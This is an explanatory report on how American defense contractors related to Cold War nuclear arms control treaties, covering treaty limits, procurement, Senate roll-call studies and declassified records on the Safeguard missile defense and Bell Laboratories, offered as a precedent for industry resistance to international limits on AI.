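# Defense contractors and Cold War arms control as a precedent for AI industry resistance to international limits

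## The treaties, the weapons and the companies that built them

Arms control means agreements between states to limit, reduce or ban weapons. From 1972 to 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed five major agreements on nuclear missiles, bombers and missile defenses, all products that large industries in both countries depended on. Proposals for international agreements to cap, pause or ban some AI development again raise the question of whether an industry can stop states that agree to limit the technology it builds. Such agreements would bind some of the richest companies in the world. There are several decades of Cold War records on how an industry behaved while its government negotiated over its products.

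### The weapons

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for the first few minutes of its flight and then coasts along an arc to its target. An ICBM (intercontinental ballistic missile) is a land-based ballistic missile that can reach another continent. Submarines carry similar missiles. SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range weapons, set the range threshold for ICBMs at 5,500 kilometers, which it describes as the shortest distance from the northeastern border of the continental United States to the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

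A missile's warhead sits inside a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. Early missiles carried one reentry vehicle, but a missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) carries several, each aimed at its own target. A small maneuvering stage releases one, adjusts its course, and releases the next. The American Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, carried three warheads, up from one on its predecessor. The Air Force could triple the warheads at a base without digging a new silo, and the increase would not change the total under a treaty that counted only silos.

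An ABM (anti-ballistic missile) system consists of radars and interceptors meant to destroy incoming missiles. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* describes how Safeguard, the American system of the early 1970s, would have worked. A long-range radar would detect a warhead several thousand miles away and predict its path. A second radar would then track it and guide the interceptors. The first interceptor, Spartan, carried a multimegaton nuclear warhead and would explode above the atmosphere. Sprint, a much faster missile with a range of 40 kilometers, would attack the warheads that got past Spartan, after the air had stripped away the lighter decoys. Computers had 10 to 20 minutes to sort the targets and aim the interceptors, despite the radar blackout that nuclear explosions cause.

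Many scientists doubted that the missile defense system would work. It depended on a few vulnerable radars, and an attacker could add warheads for much less than the defender would spend on stopping them. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under President Johnson, argued that the surest way through Soviet defenses was to put MIRVs on American missiles. Contracts for defenses in one country thus became an argument for missile contracts in the other, which is why the two governments came to negotiate about both defenses and missiles.

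A cruise missile is a jet-powered missile that flies through the atmosphere to its target, held up by small wings. It is slower than a ballistic missile but compact, and aircraft, ships, submarines and trucks can launch it.

### What the agreements limited

The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) and the treaty summaries of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports such agreements.

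| Agreement | Signed | Main limits | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | May 26, 1972 | Two missile defense sites per side, with 100 interceptors each; one site after a 1974 protocol; no defense of the whole national territory | Senate consent 88–2; in force October 1972; the US withdrew in June 2002 |
| Interim Agreement | May 26, 1972 | A freeze on launchers: 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet for ICBMs; at most 710 and 950 on submarines | Five-year term ended in October 1977; both sides kept observing it during the SALT II talks |
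| SALT II | June 18, 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers per side, falling to 2,250; lower ceilings for launchers of missiles with MIRVs | Never in force; President Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| INF Treaty | December 8, 1987 | A ban on ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Senate consent 93–5; the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991; the US withdrew in August 2019 |
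| START I | July 31, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads per side | Senate consent 93–6; in force December 1994; expired December 2009 |
| New START | April 8, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers per side | Senate consent 71–26; in force February 2011; expired February 5, 2026 |

Nothing has replaced New START. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, then offered in September 2025 to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), the United States did not respond. On the day the treaty expired, President Trump called for a new and better one. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the presidents of China, Russia and the United States agreed on November 19, 2026, to discuss nuclear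 risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals.

The agreements differed greatly in how much they limited manufacturers' business. The ABM Treaty closed off nearly all of a potential market, because a company that had hoped to help defend a whole country could now equip two sites at most. The Interim Agreement was much less restrictive. It did not cover bombers or limit the number of warheads, and it let the United States increase its submarine launch tubes from 656 to 710. American forces were already below the SALT II ceilings and could have grown under them. SALT II also expressly allowed each side to modernize its weapons and introduce one new type of light ICBM. The Congressional Research Service concludes that, over the Cold War as a whole, the agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned forces significantly.

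The INF Treaty was harsher because it abolished whole classes of modern weapons, eliminating 846 American missiles, but both sides could keep the warheads and guidance systems for use elsewhere. Each side could also station inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Americans monitored a plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets monitored one in Utah that belonged to the contractor Hercules. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight.

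START I was the first treaty to require cuts in long-range nuclear weapons. New START set lower limits but allowed modernization within them, and American spending continued. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernizing the country's nuclear forces could cost more than $95 billion a year, with a new ICBM, bomber and missile submarine all on order. Contractors that kept quiet about such a treaty may have had little to lose from it.

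### How the American government buys a weapon

An American company that builds ICBMs has one customer, the US government. A military service first decides that it needs a weapon and writes down what the weapon must do. Companies then compete to design it. The winner becomes the prime contractor, which holds the main government contract and hires subcontractors to make the engines, guidance, electronics and thousands of smaller parts, often in dozens of states.

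Congress votes on funding for weapons programs every year, passing one law to authorize each program and another to appropriate the funds. A missile that takes a decade to develop and deploy therefore needs approval in ten or more rounds of voting, and in each round the members whose districts have factories making its parts have a reason to keep it going. Contractors earn most of their revenue late, during production, so a limit imposed during development can cost a company most of what it hoped to earn.

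Dependence on a single buyer also restrains contractors. The administration that negotiates a treaty also awards the next contract, so a firm that campaigned openly against the treaty would be opposing its own customer. The government pays for most of the development and sometimes owns the plant. A contractor whose program is canceled therefore loses future work, but it has usually risked less of its own capital than a civilian manufacturer would have.

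### The companies

Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T, was the prime contractor for Safeguard, and Bell Laboratories led the design. McDonnell Douglas built the Spartan interceptor, and Martin Marietta built the Sprint. Raytheon and General Electric supplied the radars.

Boeing assembled the Minuteman ICBMs, and General Electric made the reentry vehicles for the MIRVs on the Minuteman III. Lockheed built the Navy's submarine missiles. Martin Marietta assembled the MX, a ten-warhead ICBM that the Air Force developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Boeing also built the B-52 bomber and the cruise missile it carried, while Rockwell built the B-1 bomber. Martin Marietta made the Pershing II and General Dynamics made the ground-launched cruise missile, the two American missiles that the INF Treaty abolished.

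Several of these companies appear more than once. Treaties restricted one Martin Marietta product in 1972 and another in 1987, and between the two the company won work on the MX missile. A large prime contractor usually had other weapons to sell when a treaty limited one, but a subcontractor with one product, or a town with one plant, was more exposed.

The Soviet Union had no private contractors. Government ministries owned the design bureaus and factories, including the Votkinsk plant, which built the SS-20, the main Soviet missile that the INF Treaty eliminated. The party leadership decided on treaties and the legislature's approval was a formality, so the defense industry could influence those decisions only from inside the state.

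### How a treaty comes into force, and where a company could intervene

In the United States, the executive branch negotiates arms control treaties, the Senate decides whether to consent to them, and Congress funds the agencies that carry them out and verify them, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) explains. Ratification, the final acceptance of a treaty, needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can defeat a treaty if all 100 vote.

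The ABM Treaty went from signature to entry into force in a little over four months. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it on May 26, 1972, and on June 10 the State Department (1972) recommended that Nixon send it to the Senate. *SMDC History*, by the Army historian Lang (2017), reports that the Foreign Relations Committee approved it unanimously on July 21, the full Senate consented on August 3, and the two governments exchanged the formal documents that brought it into force on October 3.

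Some agreements avoid the two-thirds rule. The Interim Agreement needed only a simple majority in each house of Congress. A president can also make nonbinding commitments without a vote, although the Senate declared in 2010 that any further arms reduction agreements must be treaties. An industry that controlled 34 Senate votes still could not have blocked every kind of limit.

Contractors can first influence arms control before talks begin, while a weapons program is being designed. They help shape what the military services ask for and where the work is done, and a program already under way changes the negotiation. The Nixon administration defended the Safeguard missile defense system partly by arguing that funding it would induce the Soviet Union to bargain, and the program survived a 1969 Senate fight by a single vote.

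Technical advice matters during the talks because a treaty's effect depends on its definitions, and the people who know the hardware best often work for its manufacturer. SALT II barred each side from increasing an ICBM silo's volume by more than 32 percent and capped long-range cruise missiles at an average of 28 per bomber. Limits like these determine which missiles a company can still sell, so a firm that could influence them would have little need to fight the treaty in public.

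Senate consent is the most visible opening. Besides voting no, senators can attach conditions or ask for something in return. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement, it added the Jackson amendment, which required future agreements to set equal limits for both countries. A doubtful senator can also hold out for a side payment, a concession that an administration makes to win over an agreement's opponents or doubters. The typical side payment is a new weapons program, and a contractor receives money for it even if the contractor didn't ask for the program.

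After a treaty permits an activity, funding decides how much of it takes place. The ABM Treaty as signed allowed a site to protect Washington, and both the Nixon administration and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted one. Congress did not fund it, Lang writes, and the administration quietly dropped the idea. Congress thus kept American defenses below the treaty's limit, but it could just as well have funded research up to that limit.

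Withdrawal is the last stage at which contractors could influence a treaty, and it requires the fewest people. The ABM and INF treaties each allowed a party to leave on six months' notice, and in both cases the president withdrew without a Senate vote. The Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that a few days after the American withdrawal took effect in June 2002, crews broke ground in Alaska on a test site for a $64 billion missile defense system. Contractors plainly gained from that withdrawal, but this does not show that they caused it. In a 2021 paper for CSBA, a defense think tank, the former senior Pentagon official Eric Edelman attributed the ABM withdrawal to missile threats from states such as North Korea and the INF withdrawal mainly to Russian violations. Contractors play no part in his explanation, which is weak evidence that they had no influence, since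 a former official has little reason to dwell on lobbying.

### Four possible outcomes

An industry blocks a limit if the agreement fails or a state abandons it, and the agreement would have survived without the industry's efforts. The second condition is harder to establish. SALT II never came into force, but Soviet troops entered Afghanistan before the Senate could vote on it, so the treaty's failure alone does not show that any contractor had the power to block it.

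An industry may instead weaken a limit, so that the agreement goes ahead with higher ceilings or wider exemptions than the governments would otherwise have chosen. The permission for a new ICBM in SALT II looks like an example, but the Air Force had its own reasons for wanting a new missile. A historian would need a record of the manufacturer asking for the permission before attributing it to the manufacturer's influence.

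In other cases the limit stays in force and the government compensates the industry with a replacement contract, help in moving to civilian production, or money for workers and towns. Compensation can be hard to tell from weakening the limit, because one new weapons program may both make up for lost business and undo the limit. It also matters who is compensated, since a new contract for a prime contractor doesn't help a machinist at a plant that closes.

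A defense company may stay silent about an arms treaty because it loses nothing under it, because it has other weapons to sell, because it fears offending its only customer, or because it expects the treaty to fail anyway. In each case the record shows no lobbying, but the four motives imply very different behavior under a limit that would end a company's main business.

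## Theories of contractor influence and statistical tests on Senate votes

Contractors who kept silent about a treaty may still have had influence, because senators know which plants are in their states without a lobbyist telling them. Since around 1970, political scientists have looked for that influence with roll-call studies, which test statistically what predicts legislators' recorded votes.

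### The theories

In his farewell address of January 1961, President Eisenhower warned against "unwarranted influence" by the military-industrial complex, his term for the combination of a large permanent military and a large arms industry. He did not explain in detail how the influence worked. Ray (1981), in *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*, set out an explanation that researchers could test on votes. According to this theory, legislators who protect military contracts in their own districts come to support the Pentagon on everything else.

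Ray's example of the narrower behavior is Robert Leggett, a California Democrat. He was among the members of the House Armed Services Committee most eager to cut military spending, but he lobbied hard for the shipyard and the air base in his district. If 8,000 of his constituents were working on a submarine, he said, he was "not about to terminate the contract". For the theory to hold, those jobs would also have had to change his votes on weapons built in other states, and his general record suggests that they did not.

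The political scientist James Kurth proposed a more specific mechanism in the early 1970s, the follow-on imperative. When a major production line is about to run out of work, he argued, the government gives it a successor weapon, usually one much like the last. Lockheed built the Polaris submarine missile, then Poseidon, then Trident. The Aerospace Industries Association's paper *Unseen Cost* (2009) gives the industry's version of the reasoning, that a specialized capability can disappear in weeks and take years to re-create. If Kurth was right, a contractor has little reason to fight a treaty as long as a new contract arrives when the old one ends. But his theory is hard to test, since the Navy would probably have wanted newer missiles even if Lockheed had been busy with other work.

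Adams (1981), in *The Politics of Defense Contracting*, studied eight of the most powerful contractors, including Boeing, General Dynamics and Rockwell. He described an "iron triangle" of firms, the Pentagon and Congress, with Congress acting mainly through its defense committees. The firms kept Washington offices, gave to campaigns through political action committees (PACs), hired former officials and sat on federal advisory committees. If influence works this way, contractors get much of what they want before a bill reaches the floor, and members of the defense committees should be more supportive of new weapons than their colleagues.

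Under another theory, such an arrangement could last because canceling a missile costs a few firms and towns a great deal but saves each taxpayer only a few dollars. An essay in The American Prospect (2001) applied this reasoning to the defense budget, arguing that the people who would gain most from cuts take no part in the debate. On this theory, contractors should have the most influence over obscure programs and the least when the public is paying attention, as it often is when the Senate debates a major treaty.

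Rebecca Thorpe argues in *The American Warfare State* (2014) that many rural and semirural areas came to depend on defense jobs, which gave their representatives strong reasons to maintain defense spending. A missile plant matters more to a small town than to Los Angeles, so total contract dollars may be a poor measure of political pressure.

The opposing view is that legislators vote on weapons according to their general beliefs about military force and the Soviet Union, and how dangerous they think the world is. If ideology drives votes, two equally conservative senators should vote alike whatever their states manufacture. If perceived threat drives votes, a foreign crisis should make senators of both parties more likely to vote for weapons, including senators whose states have no contractors.

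### How a roll-call study works

Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal advocacy group, picks 20 votes a year and scores each member of Congress by how often the member took the liberal side. Suppose two senators both score 50 percent, but Senator A's state receives $100 per resident in defense contracts and Senator B's receives $900. If B votes for missiles more often than A, their measured ideology cannot explain the difference, but the contracts might.

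One pair of senators proves little. Researchers therefore use regression, a method that in effect makes such comparisons across the whole Senate and estimates a separate coefficient for each possible influence. With invented numbers, the result might be:

*chance of voting for the missile = 0.90 − 0.80 × liberal score + 0.10 × contracts*

Here the liberal score runs from 0 to 1, and contracts are in thousands of dollars per resident. Senator A's chance of voting for the missile is 0.90 − 0.40 + 0.01, or 51 percent. Senator B's is 0.90 − 0.40 + 0.09, or 59 percent. The extra $800 in contracts per resident raises the chance by 8 percentage points, whereas lowering a senator's liberal score from 50 to 20 percent raises it by 24. A researcher with these results would report that ideology matters much more than contracts.

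Each coefficient also has a standard error, which measures its uncertainty. Researchers usually treat an effect as reliable if the coefficient is at least twice its standard error. An effect of 8 points can easily fall short of that threshold in the 100-member Senate.

### What the studies found

The Senate voted on the American ABM system often enough between 1968 and 1970 to make it a good subject for an early test. Bernstein and Anthony (1974), in *The ABM Issue in the Senate, 1968–1970*, used 14 of those votes to rank senators by how far they would go against the system. Some amendments were much more drastic than others. According to the vote database Voteview, 33 senators voted on August 12, 1970 to delete money for further work on the two Safeguard sites already under way, and 47 voted that day to strike $322.2 million for additional sites. Senators who backed a drastic amendment almost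 always backed the milder ones too, so their ranks alone were enough to reproduce 98 percent of the votes in 1968 and all of them in 1970.

Bernstein and Anthony compared these rankings with each senator's ideology and party and with the economic benefits the senator's state could expect. They found that ideology explained the positions, while party and state benefits did not. Nearly all the senators who changed position during the period moved into line with their ideology. If contracts had been a strong influence, some senators should have moved away from it. Bernstein and Anthony studied only the Senate and thought economic incentives probably mattered more in the House, where a single plant can employ a large share of a member's voters.

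Richard Fleisher's 1985 article on the B-1 bomber, another weapon with large and visible contracts, likewise found that ideology influenced senators more than economic benefits did. In *Arms Control and Strategic Arms Voting in the U.S. Senate* (1985), Wayman examined support for arms control and defense spending from 1967 to 1983. Senators still in office at the end of the 1970s took the same side on SALT II as they had on limiting ABM systems a decade earlier. Different companies stood to lose from the two limits, since SALT II covered offensive missiles and bombers. Senators mainly protecting local plants would have had less reason to be so consistent.

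James Lindsay's 1990 study of votes on strategic weapons reached a more qualified conclusion, that legislators vote their own beliefs unless the consequences of doing so are too severe (reported in Wattier and Tatalovich, 1995, *Senate Voting on Abortion Legislation Over Two Decades*). This fits Leggett's conduct well. A senator may be able to oppose most missiles but not one whose production employs thousands of people at home.

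*Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* (Bartels 1991) found a clearer effect of Pentagon spending in the House. It estimated the total that each representative wanted to spend from their combination of votes on three questions in late 1981, including an amendment to cut weapons funds by 2 percent. All three concerned the first Pentagon appropriation of the Reagan buildup. An extra $1,000 per resident in Pentagon outlays raised a representative's preferred total by $7.7 billion, with a standard error of $3.7 billion. The final bill came to almost $200 billion.

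Few states differed by as much as $1,000 per resident in Pentagon outlays. In Bartels's model, a difference of one standard deviation, a typical gap between states, corresponded to about $2 billion. A typical gap in local opinion on defense spending corresponded to about $6 billion, and a member's party to $3.9 billion. Bartels also found that voters in places with more Pentagon money tended to favor more defense spending. Multiplying his coefficients puts this indirect effect at another $3.7 billion per $1,000, although the link between money and opinion just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. His measure of outlays also covers more than manufacturers' contracts, and his model has no separate score for ideology, which may be one reason local money matters more in it than in the ABM study.

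Bartels's main finding supports the view that perceived threats drive votes. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan the next month. In 1980, average opinion favored higher defense spending in 107 of the 108 districts he sampled. He attributed about $16 billion of the 1982 appropriation to this public demand. Representatives who had won without opposition responded to it about as strongly as those who had barely won, so fear of losing the next election cannot fully explain their response.

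The best figures on missile defense come from *The Phantom Menace* (Jarvis 2001), a study of Congress in the 1990s, when the debate Reagan had started with SDI was still going on. Jarvis analyzed floor votes separately from cosponsorship, in which members add their names to a colleague's bill. He expected contractors' donations to have more effect on cosponsorship, because voters rarely notice it, while election opponents can use a floor vote against a member.

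The table gives his estimates of each factor's effect on a member's support for missile defense, measured from 0 to 1, with standard errors in parentheses. He also controlled for membership of the relevant committees.

| Factor | House votes | House cosponsorship | Senate votes | Senate cosponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican rather than Democrat | 0.50 (0.03) | −0.04 (0.03) | 0.57 (0.06) | 0.19 (0.05) |
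| Most liberal rather than least | −0.28 (0.05) | −0.08 (0.05) | −0.21 (0.08) | −0.18 (0.06) |
| Missile defense work in district or state | 0.02 (0.05) | −0.07 (0.06) | 0.06 (0.05) | −0.03 (0.04) |
| Largest contractor donations rather than none | 0.09 (0.14) | 0.52 (0.15) | 0.04 (0.11) | −0.01 (0.09) |
| Share of variation explained | 64% | 4% | 76% | 46% |

Party and ideology account for most of the voting in both chambers, and local missile defense work has no reliable effect anywhere. Donations have a large effect on cosponsorship in the House, though the model explains only 4 percent of the variation in House cosponsorship. When Jarvis analyzed the parties separately, donations also predicted cosponsorship among Senate Democrats. House committee members voted for missile defense slightly more often than their colleagues, as Adams's theory predicts, but Jarvis thought supporters of missile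 defense had probably sought out those committees.

Contractors may also have given money to members who already agreed with them. Fleisher (1993), in *PAC Contributions and Congressional Voting on National Defense*, tried to account for this in House votes with two-stage least squares, a method for separating the effect of money on votes from the effect of votes on money. He still found that contractors' donations had a statistically significant effect. The effect was small compared with that of ideology, and larger for moderates than for committed liberals or conservatives.

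Benjamin Fordham objected that these studies define economic interests too narrowly. *Economic Interests, Party, and Ideology* (1998) examined the early Cold War, when President Truman's policies stood to benefit exporters and international banks more than firms that competed with imports. He found that senators' votes closely followed the economic interests of their home states. *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* (2008) applied the argument to key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000 on military resources, intervention and foreign aid. He argued that earlier researchers had counted what a state earned by supplying the military but ignored what it stood to gain from the broader goals of security policy.

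Fordham also questioned whether ideology is a stable explanation, because its effect on votes changed enormously over the period. In the late 1940s, for example, Robert Taft and other leading Republicans resisted the Truman administration's expensive commitments abroad, including American ground forces in Europe. Cronin and Fordham (1999) found that ideology was strongly related to senators' foreign policy votes between 1947 and 1993, but that the relationship shifted. A senator's conservatism therefore predicts a vote on missiles only if we also know what conservatives of that decade believed about missiles, and economic interests may have helped shape those beliefs. Fordham's work gives economic interests a larger role in security policy, but it only weakly supports theories of contractor influence, because the interests he added were mostly those of businesses that did not make weapons.

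### Influence that votes can miss

By the time a weapon reaches a floor vote, the military services have chosen a design and the committees have written a bill. A contractor that shaped both may not need to change anyone's vote, so in the data it would look the same as a contractor without influence. Lindsay's later book, *Congress and Nuclear Weapons*, combined statistics on floor votes with evidence from committees and the histories of four weapons programs, including the MX and Pershing II missiles. As Thorpe points out, many such histories show legislators fighting hard for weapons built in their own states or districts, while most quantitative studies find that local benefits matter little. Both can be right if legislators defend local plants but otherwise vote according to their beliefs. The difference may also arise because historians tend to choose the programs that caused the biggest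 fights.

Firms may also place subcontracts to win votes. If a prime contractor spread its work evenly over all the states, every senator would have the same local stake, and a comparison between states would show no effect even if the work had won over the entire Senate. In Thorpe's online appendixes to *The American Warfare State*, the median House district had no prime contract dollars but had one subcontract. A firm courting Congress would spread subcontracts this widely, but so would a firm buying parts from the best suppliers. Studies can also overstate the effect of contracts. If the Pentagon rewards loyal legislators with contracts, the reward may look like the cause of their loyalty.

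The most technical objection is to controlling for ideology with scores that are themselves calculated from votes, including votes on weapons. The political scientists John Jackson and John Kingdon, whom Wattier and Tatalovich quote, called this practice "explaining votes with votes". Suppose that a senator would score 70 percent on the ADA scale if her state had no defense plants. Because of the plants, she supports weapons on four of the year's 20 scored votes when she would otherwise have opposed them. Each vote is worth 5 points, so her score falls to 50. The regression then compares her with a real moderate who also scores 50. The two vote alike on missiles, so the regression estimates that the contracts have no effect.

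Wattier and Tatalovich dealt with the problem in their study of abortion votes by removing those votes from the ADA scores. They then subtracted the part of each score that the characteristics of the senator's state could predict. A researcher could do the same with defense votes, but might then make the opposite error of attributing a senator's own beliefs to the state's interests, since the state may have been conservative long before it had a missile plant.

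Jarvis's results offer a partial check. When he left the ideology scores out of his Senate voting model and kept party, his estimate for local missile defense work stayed at 0.06, so controlling for ideology probably did not mask much of an effect in his data. Controlling for party could still have masked one, because a member's party may partly reflect the local defense economy. Thorpe (2016), in *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, observes that the regions whose economies grew through military investment now mostly vote Republican.

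### Small effects and close votes

Even a small effect can decide an evenly divided vote, as Fleisher argued about contractors' donations. The Senate tied over Safeguard in 1969. According to Voteview, it tied again in September 1987, and Vice President Bush cast the deciding vote against an amendment that would have limited SDI to $3.7 billion for the following fiscal year. Jarvis counted only 14 senators with a significant missile defense interest in their states on any given bill. Multiplying 14 by his estimate of 0.06 gives slightly less than one extra vote for missile defense, and the upper end of the statistical margin gives about two. His estimate is also compatible with no effect, but one senator's vote would have been enough to change the result in 1987.

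Treaty votes are much harder to swing. To defeat the ABM Treaty, 29 senators would have had to change sides, and 28 to defeat either the INF Treaty or START I. Seven would have been enough to defeat New START. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) attributes New START's approval partly to President Obama's decision to schedule the vote after the 2010 midterm elections, which gave a few moderate Republicans political cover to support it.

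Lopsided votes are also hard to analyze statistically. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty 88 to 2, and no regression can establish what set the two opponents apart. Most roll-call research on arms therefore covers weapons funding, and applying it to treaties requires an inference. If local contracts swayed only one or two senators on missile defense, where contractors had a direct interest, they are unlikely to have swayed 28 on a treaty. Weapons funding needs only a simple majority and comes up every year, so contractors' local ties were more likely to save a weapon than to defeat a treaty.

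## Government archives on the first American missile defense, 1967 to 1976

Roll-call votes don't show what contractors told officials in private. Some of those conversations about the first American missile defense are now public because the government has declassified many of the Nixon White House's papers about it. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) contains 20 documents from those and related files. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) uses the Nixon papers to explain why the government built a missile defense and then closed it almost immediately.

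### From Sentinel to Safeguard

The Army had wanted to deploy a missile defense since 1960. In 1965, it and Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, proposed a national system against the missiles that China was expected to build. Burr writes that a panel of presidential science advisers recommended against it and that Defense Secretary McNamara accepted the panel's basic arguments. McNamara also had a 1964 Pentagon calculation that, for 70 percent of Americans to survive a Soviet attack, the United States would have to spend at least $2 billion on limiting damage for every $1 billion the Soviets added to their forces. For 90 percent to survive, the ratio was six to one.

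President Johnson overruled McNamara in 1967. According to Spinardi, Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election. China had also tested its first hydrogen bomb in June, and the Soviet premier had rejected McNamara's appeal to limit defenses. Gallagher adds in *Congress and Missile Defense* that Democrats in Congress had also warned Johnson about the election.

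Contractors' main influence was on the design. Bell Laboratories' *History of ABM Development* describes a December 1966 meeting at which McNamara asked top executives of the Bell telephone companies to help him find a cheaper way to deploy a defense. Bell Laboratories and Western Electric then studied the problem for six months. The Pentagon specified the threat, capped the cost at $5 billion and set a deadline of 54 months for the first operating site. The companies recommended 23 radars, 480 long-range Spartan interceptors and 455 short-range Sprints.

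On September 18, 1967, McNamara announced a light defense against China, soon named Sentinel. The initial plan called for the same number of radars and Spartans as the companies' study, but only 220 Sprints. So the companies that would build Sentinel had largely designed it, at the government's request, and had no need to lobby over its general shape. The decision to deploy a defense at all is harder to attribute to them, because Johnson had strong electoral reasons for it.

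Ten of Sentinel's 15 planned locations were major cities. When construction began near Boston in late 1968, residents objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby that might explode by accident. Critics called the sites "megaton magnets" that would draw Soviet fire onto the cities. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, halted the program on February 6, 1969.

Nixon announced a revised version, Safeguard, on March 14. It would have up to 12 sites, mostly away from cities, and the first two would protect Minuteman missiles in Montana and North Dakota. The equipment hardly changed. That month Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that Safeguard's supporters disagreed about its purpose. Some wanted to protect the missiles and opposed any larger defense of cities, which they thought would provoke an arms race. Others regarded Safeguard as the first step toward such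 a defense.

### The Senate vote of August 6, 1969

On March 10, Nixon's adviser Bryce Harlow estimated that the Senate would reject the revised plan by 58 votes to 42. Nixon's staff argued about tactics. Patrick Buchanan wanted to release secret information about Soviet and Chinese forces at the right moment to embarrass Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading opponent. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's military assistant, warned that a scare campaign would alienate educated Americans.

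Congressional committees had traditionally relied on government experts for advice about weapons, but that spring they also heard outside scientists. In one survey that Spinardi cites, 20 of the 32 scientists who testified opposed the system. The administration looked for scientists on its own side, and in April Kissinger sent Harlow a "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM", although the memo described them as people who probably favored the system.

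Nixon lobbied senators personally and told his staff to concentrate on the undecided. The closest vote came on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, which would have stopped Safeguard but spared research on other missile defenses. The Senate split 50 to 50, which was enough to defeat the amendment, and Vice President Agnew also voted against it. Voteview records that senators rejected a milder amendment 70 to 27 the next day, which would have let development continue but barred the purchase of operational missiles, and that the House refused in October, by 270 to 93, to remove money for missile defense research.

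Nixon took the credit in a memo of August 7. He asked his aides to publicize how far the vote count had moved since his television speech, and wrote that probably no president had ever talked to more senators about one issue. Safeguard had gained eight votes over Harlow's estimate, but Nixon had good reason to exaggerate his part. Bernstein and Anthony also found that senators who changed position mostly moved toward the side that fit their ideology, which suggests that Nixon was often persuading people who already leaned his way.

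### Bell Laboratories asks to leave

Safeguard's effectiveness remained in doubt after it won the vote. In January 1970, Kissinger told Nixon that many technical people, including some in the Army's own missile defense agency, doubted that the first sites would make an appreciable difference. One Army analysis estimated that these sites would save only 20 of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack.

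Early in 1970, Bell Laboratories exchanged letters with the Army about completing the second phase of Safeguard and then gradually withdrawing from missile defense. The White House believed the company wanted to leave because the work was turning from advanced research into management and engineering, and because it disliked public criticism of its military role.

On April 9, two Bell executives, Julius Molnar and Brockway McMillan, gave Laurence Lynn of Kissinger's staff a different explanation. They said that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but could not perform the missions the government claimed for it. Lynn wrote to Kissinger on April 14, and Kissinger reported the executives' view to Nixon the next day in *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard* (1970).

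Molnar and McMillan objected to each of the system's missions. The defense of Minuteman depended on a few large radars to guide the interceptors, and Molnar and McMillan estimated that six to ten Soviet SS-11 missiles could destroy those radars. They conceded that the Soviets would first have to put several warheads on each SS-11 and make the warheads fall faster, so that they arrived very close together. But they expected the Soviets to be able to do this before Safeguard was ready.

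In a Chinese attack, Safeguard's long-range radar could not distinguish warheads from decoys such as balloons while they were in space, so the defenders would have to wait until the atmosphere separated them. By then the interceptors could protect only an area of some 200 miles around each site, leaving much of the country undefended. Safeguard's third mission, protecting bomber bases, would fail if Soviet submarines made a surprise attack with missiles on low trajectories.

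The two executives blamed the change from Sentinel to Safeguard, because the government was now using Bell's components for a job they were not designed for. They also blamed delays and official exaggeration. They said that three guidance radars at each site instead of one would help but would cost a great deal. They did not think Safeguard would be a good base for a better system.

Lynn did not believe these were Bell's real reasons. He wrote that the arguments had been public for at least a year, and he could not accept that they had suddenly become convincing enough to trouble the company's conscience. He also thought the account was self-serving, since Bell took credit for the components that worked and blamed everyone else for the system's weaknesses. He pointed out that Sentinel had also been meant to defend Minuteman, so the change of mission was a poor excuse. He suspected the real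 reason was a change inside the company, rising costs or, worst of all, a serious technical problem that Bell could see coming.

Kissinger called the technical criticisms "neither novel nor particularly impressive", but told Nixon they could be devastating coming from the company in charge of the system. According to Burr, Nixon wrote on the memo that the real reasons were probably "their scientists & P.R. fears".

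Later events make a hidden technical problem unlikely. Bell Laboratories' *Management and Overall Approach* reports that the company completed the system on schedule and to specification. Its final series of tests in the Pacific had 46 successes and seven failures, three of which the company blamed on the target. Others had reached the same technical conclusions. The science advisers had criticized the radars in January, and the Army had earlier asked for two at each site. But the Army was not neutral, because it was promoting another system for defending missile silos.

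Nixon may have guessed correctly, but that would not mean Bell's technical case was insincere. Scientists who thought Safeguard was nearly useless would have been especially unhappy to take public criticism for building it.

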